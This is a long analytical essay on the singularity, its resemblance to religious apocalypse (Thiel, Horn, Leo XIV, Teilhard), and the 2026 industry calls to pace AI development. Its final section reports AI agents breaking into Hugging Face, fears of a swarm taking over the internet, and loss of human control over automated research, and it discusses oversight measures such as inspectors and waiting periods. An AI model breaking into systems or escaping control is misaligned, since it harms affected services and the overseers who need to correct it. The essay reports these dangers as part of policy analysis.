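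Kahn also reads Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on simulations as a statement of religious belief. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach a posthuman stage, almost no posthuman civilisations run simulations of their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Kahn treats the third as Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom does compare the simulators to gods, so the religious reading has some basis, but a reader who attends only to that comparison will miss his argument.

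### The TESCREAL critique

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, who also criticises merging with machines, grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, an early libertarian form of it;
- singularitarianism;
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through space;
- rationalism, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking;
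- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited money and time;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a hope of utopia through AI, and that they inherit ideas from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They want engineers to build testable systems for defined tasks instead of trying to build one machine for everything.

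Hughes's history supports part of this. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later absorbed most of the extropians. Peter Thiel was the main funder of Yudkowsky's institute. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. But Hughes reports that nearly all transhumanists today oppose any control over who has children. In his surveys of the association's members between 2003 and 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. In 2009, the libertarians and singularitarians campaigned to take over its board.

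The label is therefore useful for tracing money and friendships, but it is a poor guide to what any one person wants, because it groups people racing to build superintelligence with people who want to ban it. An idea's origin in eugenics is a good reason to ask whose lives its supporters value, but it does not determine whether AI could escape human control.

Cremer and Kemp, who study catastrophic risk, make a narrower criticism. They object that their field often defines existential risk as the loss of a vast future, based on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people don't share. They propose separating the study of extinction from these values. Someone who doesn't want to become posthuman could then still work on preventing extinction.

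### Does the likeness discredit the forecast?

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) draws a policy conclusion from the religious form of AI warnings more openly than most critics do. Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in AI and concludes that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, because they mainly reveal fears that people have had since ancient times.

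Thelot finds all six only by combining different people's beliefs. The prophecy that AI will free people from their bodies comes from optimists such as Kurzweil, and the threat to survival comes from those who warn about AI. Thelot also describes the catastrophe as necessary for paradise to arrive, but people who warn of extinction are trying to prevent the catastrophe.

The conclusion would not follow even if the match were perfect. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and a warning about one would be just as urgent even if the story were familiar. Nuclear war could also darken the sun with smoke from burning cities, as in the Book of Revelation, and that danger is real because roughly 12,000 warheads exist.

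Nearly any warning of extinction would sound like Revelation, whether true or false, so the resemblance is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a warning a 10 percent chance of being right, and that 90 percent of true warnings and 95 percent of false ones sound like Revelation. Noticing the resemblance should lower the estimate only to 9.5 percent. Suppose instead that the person giving the warning has repeatedly postponed the date without explaining why, and that this happens with 20 percent of true warnings and 60 percent of false ones. The estimate should then fall from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. It is therefore more useful to look for specific bad habits than for a general likeness.

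The comparison with religion can help to find those habits because it draws attention to motives, such as the wish not to die or to be among the few who save the world. Religion News Service reports that the physicist and science writer Adam Becker sees a commercial motive, arguing that those who predict doom "serve the same interests" as those who promise salvation. Talk of godlike machines may impress investors, but a warning that persuaded governments to halt the research would ruin those investors.

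Hughes quotes a list of differences between the singularity and a religious apocalypse from a 2012 version of Wikipedia, presumably written by a singularitarian. On this list, the singularity has natural causes, its outcome is uncertain and depends on human action, it involves no privileges for insiders or revenge on unbelievers, and the reasons for expecting it are based on evidence. The point about natural causes is sound, but the others hold only for some writers. Kurzweil describes unstoppable trends that leave little to human action, and Moravec describes a future in which those who upload early have privileges.

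### Telling a mechanism from a myth

Eden concludes in a review of the debate that "pulp" singularities are not scientific hypotheses. One way to recognise the singularity hypotheses that are scientific is to ask whether anything could change the predicted outcome. If computing power and research effort drive progress in AI, cutting either should slow it, and researchers can check whether it does. A forecast that no war, law or shortage could delay is closer to a belief in divine providence than to a scientific hypothesis.

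Another test is how forecasters revise their dates. Someone who uses evidence well should sometimes move a date earlier and sometimes later, in no predictable pattern. Someone who says "in twenty years" every year fails this test, because the date always moves one year later. Kurzweil has the opposite problem, since he kept his dates even after computers fell far short of his forecast.

Kelly thinks the singularity will always seem about to happen, because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off. He is right about steady doubling, which has no special date because moving along the curve only multiplies everything by a constant. Hyperbolic growth does have a special date, and people can test for it by measuring whether the growth rate keeps rising, as the 1960 population equation required. Similar measurements can show whether AI research is speeding up as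 AI does more of it.

Each part of a forecast also needs its own evidence. Trends in computing can help predict how soon machines will outperform people, but they aren't evidence that anyone can resurrect the dead. A million words of someone's letters contain about five million bits, while a brain has around 10^15 connections. A faster computer could produce many different minds that might have written those letters, with no way to tell which one was the person who died.

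## Christian uses of the singularity: end-times preaching, Peter Thiel and Pope Leo XIV

Robert Geraci found Christian patterns in the books of engineers who mostly rejected the Christian God. Believing Christians have their own uses for the singularity, and they too disagree about it. Some preachers think AI will serve the beast of the Book of Revelation, while the investor Peter Thiel is more afraid of the people who want to stop AI. Pope Leo XIV has called for slower AI development without predicting the end of the world. Followers of an older tradition, which began with the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, hope that human minds will join together, and they welcome machines that help.

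### The image and the mark of the beast

In Revelation 13, a beast rises from the sea and gains power over every nation. A second beast persuades people to make an image of the first, and gives the image breath so that it can speak and have anyone who refuses to worship it killed. The second beast also makes everyone take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without it.

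Preachers who find AI in this chapter usually reason in four steps:

1. The chapter describes events that are still to come.
2. An image that speaks, and can tell who worships it, sounds like an AI system connected to surveillance cameras.
3. A mark that controls buying and selling sounds like an implant linked to digital payments.
4. The promise of eternal life through machines is a false gospel. In Genesis, the serpent tells Eve that she will not die and will be like God, and the singularity seems to offer the same without repentance or Christ.

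The American writer and broadcaster Thomas Horn extended this reading, suggesting that the mark of the beast might alter the genes of those who took it. The subtitle of *Pandemonium's Engine*, a book he edited in 2011, links transhumanism to "Satan's Imminent and Final Assault on the Creation of God". The Oxford mathematician John Lennox is more cautious. In his 2020 book *2084*, he compares the beast's government to a story by the physicist Max Tegmark in which a company's AI takes over the world, but he doesn't claim that any present system is the beast. Lennox also contrasts the hope that humans will turn themselves into gods with the Christian belief that God became human.

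Most historians reject the first step. They think John was attacking the Roman Empire, whose subjects in Asia Minor had temples and statues for worshipping emperors. Revelation gives the beast's number as 666. Hebrew letters also serve as numbers, and those in "Neron Caesar" add up to 666 (50 + 200 + 6 + 50 + 100 + 60 + 200).

Even a reader who accepts the first step has little reason to choose AI and implants over other technologies. In 1981 the American author Mary Stewart Relfe connected the mark with barcodes, and later candidates included credit cards, microchips and Covid vaccines. AI fits the talking image better than a barcode does, but readers have matched the description to so many inventions that it is poor evidence about the latest one.

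It is hard to tell how many Christians connect AI with the end times. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39 percent of American adults and 63 percent of evangelical Protestants said humanity was living in the end times. That is a large potential audience, but people can believe the end is near without connecting it to AI.

On this reading, people should refuse the mark and remain faithful, but that advice is little help to a government. The advice could also frighten someone who needs medical help. In Revelation, people who take the mark also worship the beast, so even on a literal reading a paralysed person who uses an implant to move a cursor has not taken the mark.

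### How Thiel gets from fear to the Antichrist

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and he used to fund Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* reports that he presented an early version of his ideas about the Antichrist at a scholarly conference in Paris in 2023. In autumn 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco. Michaelson's *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist* reports that tickets cost $200 and the organisers allowed no phones. Recordings still leaked. Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026.

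The fullest account in his own words is an interview with the Hoover Institution, recorded in October 2024. Thiel starts from what he calls a plot hole in two novels from the early twentieth century, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man becomes ruler of the world, but neither author gives people a good reason to submit to him. Thiel thinks the missing reason is fear:

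1. Since 1945, people have been able to imagine destroying the world. They feared nuclear weapons first, and later engineered diseases and AI.
2. No country can remove these dangers alone, so people look for a global solution. Thiel's example is Nick Bostrom, who has written that such problems require effective global governance.
3. To stop everyone from building dangerous AI, a world government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
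4. People would normally refuse to live under such a government, but they might accept it if they were frightened enough. The Antichrist could therefore come to power "by talking about Armageddon all the time" and promising "peace and safety", the words that Paul associates with sudden destruction in his first letter to the Thessalonians.
5. Nobody could leave this state or check its power, so it would become a tyranny.

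Thiel says the Antichrist can be a type of person (such as Nero or Napoleon), a system (such as communism), or one final dictator. He calls his theory speculative and does not know how literally to take the Bible. Someone who doesn't believe in the Antichrist could therefore accept nearly all of the argument as a warning about tyranny.

Thiel also thinks the world state might fail at its one task, so that the AI "still goes mad" and the catastrophe happens anyway. He compares his question, "Antichrist or Armageddon?", with "One world or none", the title of a 1946 film about the atomic bomb. The film's title makes world government sound like the only way to survive, while Thiel makes both options sound terrible in the hope that people will look for a third.

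Thiel was less restrained in San Francisco, where he said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century but in the twenty-first is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Gizmodo quotes him as giving the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called both of them, along with Bostrom, "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. This misrepresents Yudkowsky, who wants to stop research that could lead to superintelligence but supports research into making people smarter.

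### What remains if the Antichrist is left out

Fear leads people to accept powers they would otherwise resist. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance. Reason reports that Thiel cites the act as part of a global system of financial control. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic Christian commentary, presents as the centre of his message the idea that people who fear the risks of freedom will give it up for safety.

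It is much less certain that an AI treaty would lead to a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites since the 1960s without governing the countries it visits. AI inspectors could likewise monitor the largest data centres without monitoring everyone's keystrokes.

That may not last. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 advanced chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year, it would need about 400 chips after five years and fewer than two after ten. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary offices and homes or give up. Thiel's talk of keystroke monitoring exaggerates what a ban would require now, but it could become a fair description of a permanent one. A treaty that delayed superintelligence by ten years to allow work on safety would need much less surveillance than one that tried to prevent it for ever.

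Thiel concludes that people should worry about both dangers but "way more" about the Antichrist, because nobody else does. Lack of attention to a danger can be a reason to study it, but it doesn't make the danger likely. Others have thought about this danger too. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan warned about permanent world dictatorship and argued that a world government would make it more likely. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow also rejects the claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist.

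Comparing the two dangers requires estimates of both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treaty cuts the chance of extinction by AI from 10 percent to 4 percent and creates a 3 percent chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the treaty is worth having, but it wouldn't be if the chance of tyranny were 8 percent. Thiel estimates neither risk, so he identifies a danger of an AI treaty without showing that it outweighs the treaty's benefit.

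Thiel's second argument doesn't depend on world government. In the interview he grants that new technologies are dangerous, but thinks it is "even more dangerous not to do them". He expects that if the economy stops growing, people will be able to gain only at one another's expense, and politics will become nasty and eventually totalitarian. *Peter Thiel’s katechon theology* (Mulgrave, 2026) sums up this side of his thought as the view that technological advance works against tyranny.

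This fear is reasonable for a society with no growth at all. But the world economy grew for two centuries without superintelligence, and pausing one kind of AI research would not stop other technology from advancing. Thiel would have to show that AI is the only remaining source of growth. Technology has also helped tyrants, and the surveillance state he fears would depend on advanced computers.

Thiel's own example shows that fear of a world state can also justify abuses. Reason quotes him praising an anti-communist outlook under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". He warns that people can use fear of Armageddon to gain power, but fear of communism can serve the same purpose, and someone could also gain power by constantly talking about the Antichrist.

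### Palantir's owner and the theologians

In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) objects that the Antichrist Thiel describes resembles anyone who would regulate Thiel's investments. Palantir benefits from weak oversight of surveillance, and Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI companies. Thiel had long disliked world government, and a financial interest doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to check whether he applies the argument evenly. He does not seem to. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist could use Palantir's surveillance technology. A government that monitored every keystroke would need software to make sense of the results, so a person with Thiel's fears should worry about selling that software as well as regulating it.

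Joe Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, replies that people might dismiss the subject if a random investor took it up, but that Thiel is one of the leading thinkers of our time. Lonsdale is Thiel's friend and co-founded Palantir with him, so his praise is not independent. His better reason is that old models can help people think about new problems, and that the story of a tyrant whom people welcome as a benefactor is useful to remember.

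Lichtenberg also argues that the theory closes the debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with a legionnaire of the Antichrist. In Thiel's account, these legionnaires don't know whom they are serving. This makes the accusation gentler but also impossible to answer, because he expects them to be sincere and to argue well.

Theologians have objected to Thiel's use of the Bible. Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians mentions a *katechon*, Greek for "restrainer", that holds back the "man of lawlessness". Much of Thiel's interest in it comes from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member. In San Francisco, Thiel called the United States the natural candidate for both the restrainer and the Antichrist. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what the restrainer is. The passage therefore cannot establish that the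 restrainer is the United States or any other country.

Thiel's other main influence is René Girard, his teacher at Stanford, who thought that societies keep order by uniting against a scapegoat and that the Bible exposes this violence. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* argues that Girard's work cannot support a restrainer that relies on force. The choice of Thunberg and Yudkowsky is also awkward for a follower of Girard, because naming a few individuals as servants of ultimate evil looks very much like scapegoating them.

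In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published "The Pope and the Antichrist" in the magazine *First Things*. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) prints long extracts. Thiel claims that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living at the end of time but waited until after he retired to say so openly. He cites a 2015 letter in which Benedict wrote that the power of the Antichrist was spreading. The essay then considers whom Benedict might have suspected. It raises his successor, Francis, but turns instead to Hans Küng, a theologian who had been Benedict's colleague at Tübingen and later sought an ethic that all religions could share.

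The National Catholic Reporter, however, thought the essay insinuated that Francis was an Antichrist figure, and Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says that Thiel misunderstands Benedict. The letter shows that Benedict saw a spiritual danger, but not that he expected the end soon. The First Letter of John says that many antichrists have already come, so Christians in any century could speak of the Antichrist's power. The evidence about Küng is even weaker. In Solovyov's story the Antichrist has an honorary doctorate from Tübingen and promises peace, but Jesus also blessed peacemakers.

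The end of that story is a bigger problem for Thiel. The Antichrist offers each Christian church what it has always wanted, and most of their members accept. Then Elder John, who leads the remaining Orthodox believers, asks him to confess his faith in Christ, and he cannot. Because the test is about belief rather than regulation, a pope who wants rules for AI can pass it and a businessman who opposes all such rules might fail.

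The Catechism, the official summary of Catholic doctrine, describes the deception of the Antichrist as a false messianism in which "man glorifies himself in place of God". This could apply to a world government that promised perfect safety, but it applies at least as well to people who promise to use computers to abolish death.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, calls Thiel's career "a prolonged act of heresy against the liberal consensus", according to nss magazine. He thinks Thiel challenges the foundations of life in a shared society. The theologian Massimo Faggioli described Thiel's Rome lectures as "an operation hostile to the papacy". This description is more about Thiel's purpose than his argument, but Thiel has since given it some support. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel now reportedly sees Leo's openness to AI regulation as unwitting help for the Antichrist.

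### Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Leo XIV signed one about AI on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Latin title means "magnificent humanity", and the letter's subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIV had told his cardinals in 2025 that he chose his name partly because of that earlier letter and because AI now raises similar questions about work and human dignity.

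Leo presents a choice between Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem. In Genesis, people who share one language try to make a name for themselves by building a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, returned exiles repair Jerusalem's ruined walls together, many of them working on the stretch beside their own house. People use skill and tools in both stories, so Leo's choice is about what people build and whom it serves. He can therefore oppose some AI projects without opposing technology.

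The story of Babel can be used to argue for or against regulating AI. Someone with Thiel's fears could read it as a warning against world government, because God breaks up a humanity that is too united. Leo's critics could quote it against an international agreement on AI. Christians can find a warning against pride in the story, but they still need other arguments to decide whether that warning applies to a company or its regulator.

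The encyclical also discusses transhumanism and posthumanism. Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?* connects this with Benanti's criticism of a new culture in which technology surpasses human biological and social limits. Catholics believe that every person is a unity of body and soul made in the image of God, and that human dignity does not depend on ability. If that is right, people who think more slowly than a machine are worth no less, and nobody needs an implant to matter. This is a good answer to Ray Kurzweil's warning that those who refuse to upgrade will lose their place in the debate, but it does not address Elon Musk's fear that humans will lose control, since people can have full dignity and still be powerless.

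*Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier Vatican note on AI from January 2025, warns against treating AI as a substitute for God. It says that traditional idols had mouths but could not speak, whereas AI can at least seem to, and it cites the verse in Revelation about the talking image of the beast. Horn would take that verse as a prediction, but *Antiqua et Nova* uses it to describe a temptation that people face today and sets no date.

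*Magnifica Humanitas* is religious in the same way. Leo believes that Christ will return, but he doesn't predict when or treat AI as a sign of it. So his call to slow down isn't apocalyptic in the sense used here, and it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If AI changes work, education and war faster than people can judge the effects, they have a reason to slow it even if the risk of extinction is zero. That reason disappears if development is already slow enough for them to judge the effects.

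Delay has the same drawback for Leo as for Bill Joy: useful medicines may arrive later. Leo also has no power to enforce a slower pace, and competing companies may ignore him. But he speaks to more than a billion Catholics in rival countries, which could help build the trust those countries would need for any agreement. His secular allies rely on measurements of what AI can do, so someone who rejects his theology can still accept his conclusion on those grounds.

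### Teilhard and the Christian transhumanists

Teilhard was a palaeontologist as well as a priest. He wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s, but his superiors refused to let him publish it, and it appeared only after his death in 1955. He believed that matter tends to become more complex, and that greater complexity brings greater consciousness. Atoms had formed living cells, and animals had developed brains. He thought humans were now covering the Earth with a layer of thought, the *noosphere*. It would become more closely connected until minds converged at an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ.

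This is a composite intelligence on the largest scale. Teilhard included machines in it, though he did not need a separate machine mind. In a 1947 essay he wrote excitedly about the new electronic computers, which he thought would multiply human minds' power to calculate and combine ideas.

Vernor Vinge feared that minds in close contact would lose the boundaries between them. Teilhard expected the opposite and argued that "union differentiates". Cells in a body become more specialised as they work together, and people who love each other can become more fully themselves. The comparison with love is appealing, but the one with cells should worry anyone who wants to remain a person, because the body replaces even highly specialised cells when they fail.

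Teilhard did not think a happy ending was certain. He considered it possible that evil would grow alongside good until humanity divided, with some accepting Omega and others refusing it. He also placed the end far in the future. In a famously harsh 1961 review of his book, the biologist Peter Medawar accused him of passing off poetic language as science. Medawar was right that Teilhard gave no way to measure the rise of consciousness or to test whether it converges. The book therefore cannot support a forecast about AI, though as theology it may still give Christians a reason to hope.

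The Vatican warned in 1962 that Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's works contained serious errors, though Popes Benedict XVI and Francis both later mentioned him with approval. His friend Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. Dante had used a similar Italian verb, *trasumanar*, more than six centuries earlier for passing beyond the human on the way to God.

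The Christian Transhumanist Association, founded in 2014, takes up this older meaning. Its members believe that God is renewing creation and that people should take part by working against illness, hunger and death. They argue that Christians may use technology to heal because Jesus healed the sick, and they see no clear point at which healing must stop. They can also quote Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, who wrote that God became human so that humans might become divine.

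Lennox would reply that Athanasius was describing a gift from God, which nobody can engineer. The Christian transhumanists can accept this and still support better medicine, but they can then no longer claim that technology or a longer life brings salvation. Thiel made a related point to Douthat in 2025, saying that from an orthodox Christian point of view transhumanism doesn't go far enough, because it changes the body and leaves out the soul.

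### One treaty and one implant

The four positions suggest different responses to a treaty under which governments would license the largest data centres and admit foreign inspectors. Horn's readers might see the beginnings of the beast's government, and Thiel would see people trading freedom for a promise of safety. Both would fear the treaty, but Horn's readers would also fear the AI, whereas Thiel would want companies to keep developing it. Leo could support the treaty as a way for people to take responsibility for what they build. Teilhard welcomed almost anything that brought nations closer together, so he might have trusted the inspectors too quickly.

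An implant that connects healthy people to AI would divide these Christians differently. Thiel and Horn's readers both distrust world government, but they would disagree about the implant, since Thiel has invested in a company that makes brain implants. A Christian transhumanist could accept it if it helped people to love and serve others. Leo's concern for the person would lead to questions about whether workers could refuse the implant and keep their jobs, and who would control its signals. Governments will need answers to those questions before anyone sells the device, and Revelation does not provide them.

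## The runaway argument in the 2026 calls to slow AI development

In 2026, Pope Leo XIV asked for slower AI development on moral grounds. Many of the people who build AI asked for it that same year because they thought AI research might accelerate beyond their control. They used I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion as a secular argument for policy.

### Three appeals from inside the industry

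On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Notebookcheck adds that both companies then endorsed the letter. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, reprints the full text, in which the signatories argue as follows:

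1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it.
3. Society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.
4. The tools for slowing everyone together do not exist, so the US government should support an international effort to develop them.

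The signatories wanted a way to slow AI research but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Fortune (2026) called their wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The vagueness probably helped rivals sign the same letter, but it leaves open what evidence should make governments slow the research.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

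Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He now expects that "an extra year or two" of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

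Chan and colleagues published their paper on the intelligence explosion on 28 September. According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), the 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and all of them speak only for themselves. They point out that only a few thousand people research the most advanced AI. A company that automated this work could add the equivalent of millions more by copying its AI researchers. If progress became ten times as fast, a year's progress would take about five weeks.

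The authors fear that AI would then change faster than society could adapt, that people would lose control of the automated research, and that one company or country could gain overwhelming power. In the most extreme case, they think humanity could die out. They ask governments to require standard reports on automation, consider resident inspectors like those in American nuclear power stations, develop ways to halt particular AI research jobs, and prepare emergency plans.

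They also describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, and do not claim that an explosion has happened, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio*. Amodei, by contrast, reports the acceleration as a fact. Both could be right, because a feedback loop can speed up research without running away.

### What changes without the word "singularity"

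The word "singularity" does not appear in the July letter. Amodei writes about recursive self-improvement, and Chan and colleagues write about an intelligence explosion. Clark signed the letter and co-wrote the paper, but he still uses the older word in his newsletter, as when he considers whether "the singularity could be delayed".

The runaway argument is easier to test without the idea of a singularity, because its supporters don't have to defend the claim that the future is unknowable or name the year in which the human era ends. A government can't do much with a warning that human affairs will soon become unpredictable, but it can ask a company how fast its research is going and what share of the work machines do.

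The 2026 calls also no longer include a merger with machines; people supervise the new intelligence from outside. In practice, though, an AI laboratory already resembles one of Vernor Vinge's "combination organisms", since people choose the questions and AI does more and more of the work. Amodei's proposals are partly meant to stop the human role in this combination from becoming a formality.

Part of the apocalyptic pattern remains, in that Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases if people first get through a dangerous period. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from 30 November, Amodei (2026) thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

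### Signs that the loop has begun

Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 percent in March. Claude counts as leading work that it completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and a model may overrate a related model's work. The share could also rise because Claude takes on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

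Even taken at face value, 26 percent doesn't imply a large acceleration. If Claude did its part instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the work would go about 35 percent faster. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to lead half of the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps people with the part they lead.

Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company approved in May. Code is easier to count than research, but a company can write much more code without learning anything new about AI.

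In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this from its own measurements and said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

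Willison gives a smaller example that shows the loop more clearly. OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the cost of running its AI by 20 percent. The same budget then buys 25 percent more AI work, and OpenAI can use some of it for further research. This is one turn of the loop, and a runaway requires each further turn to produce a gain at least as large as the last.

### Signs that it is not running away

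In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the part of research that company figures mostly leave out. According to Clark, they took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the results like any other submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

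The authors rejected both papers, one of them strongly. The agents had solved the engineering problems, but they settled on a narrow approach too early, did not respond to feedback and found it hard to abandon ideas that weren't working. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question one way may judge a different approach harshly. Anthropic has also released stronger models since.

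Still, the result fits a wider pattern of successes. In another test that Clark describes, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a program that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. OpenAI's unreleased Astra model then solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. In each of these successes, people had chosen a problem whose answer could be checked. If choosing good questions remains a human job, waiting for people will continue to slow the loop.

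The companies' own data also show little sign of a runaway. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report released with the model in September. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Cunningham and colleagues, mentioned earlier in connection with Good, concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

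None of this refutes Amodei's impression that progress sped up over the summer. Research that went 50 percent faster would feel dramatic to the people doing it, but it would still be well short of twice as fast.

The think tank IFP reached a similar verdict on the July letter. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but thought people understand much less about how far that automation would accelerate AI. It still supported some preparation, which seems reasonable because governments need time to develop ways to slow AI development, and having them ready commits governments to much less than using them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, did not expect a model to train its own successor from start to finish in 2026, but thought it could happen within a year or two, probably with a less advanced model first.

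### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law targeting the loop directly. After training a model more capable than any before it, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), he compared this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety research.

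A minimum wait would rule out the ever-shorter doublings that make the 1960 population equation reach infinity. Even if AI could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would barely limit the pace, since it would allow 26.

The rule limits the number of generations but not the size of each improvement, so a few very large steps could still be dangerous. Companies could also continue their research with the previous model while they waited. But the wait would give people time to study the new model before it influenced its successor, which may matter more than the delay itself.

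Anthropic also postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. Google, meanwhile, had released four new models since mid-October. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

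Some people who share Amodei's fears think his plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) supports much of the plan but writes that companies are already giving their evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, the evaluators may miss the research Amodei wants them to check.

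### Critics who see a different danger

The journalist Nafeez Ahmed thinks that people who make the runaway argument are looking for the danger in the wrong place. In *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*, written around 2023, he argued that AI was nearing its limits because it only finds patterns in data. People, he argued, can also guess at explanations that go beyond what they have observed, and nobody knows how to build a machine that does this. He took the fact that OpenAI was not working on a fifth generation of its model as a sign of the slowdown.

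OpenAI has since released fifth and sixth generations, and Astra's proofs are hard to reconcile with Ahmed's claim that such systems cannot produce new knowledge. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found look a little like the weakness he described, but they are much narrower than the permanent barrier he expected.

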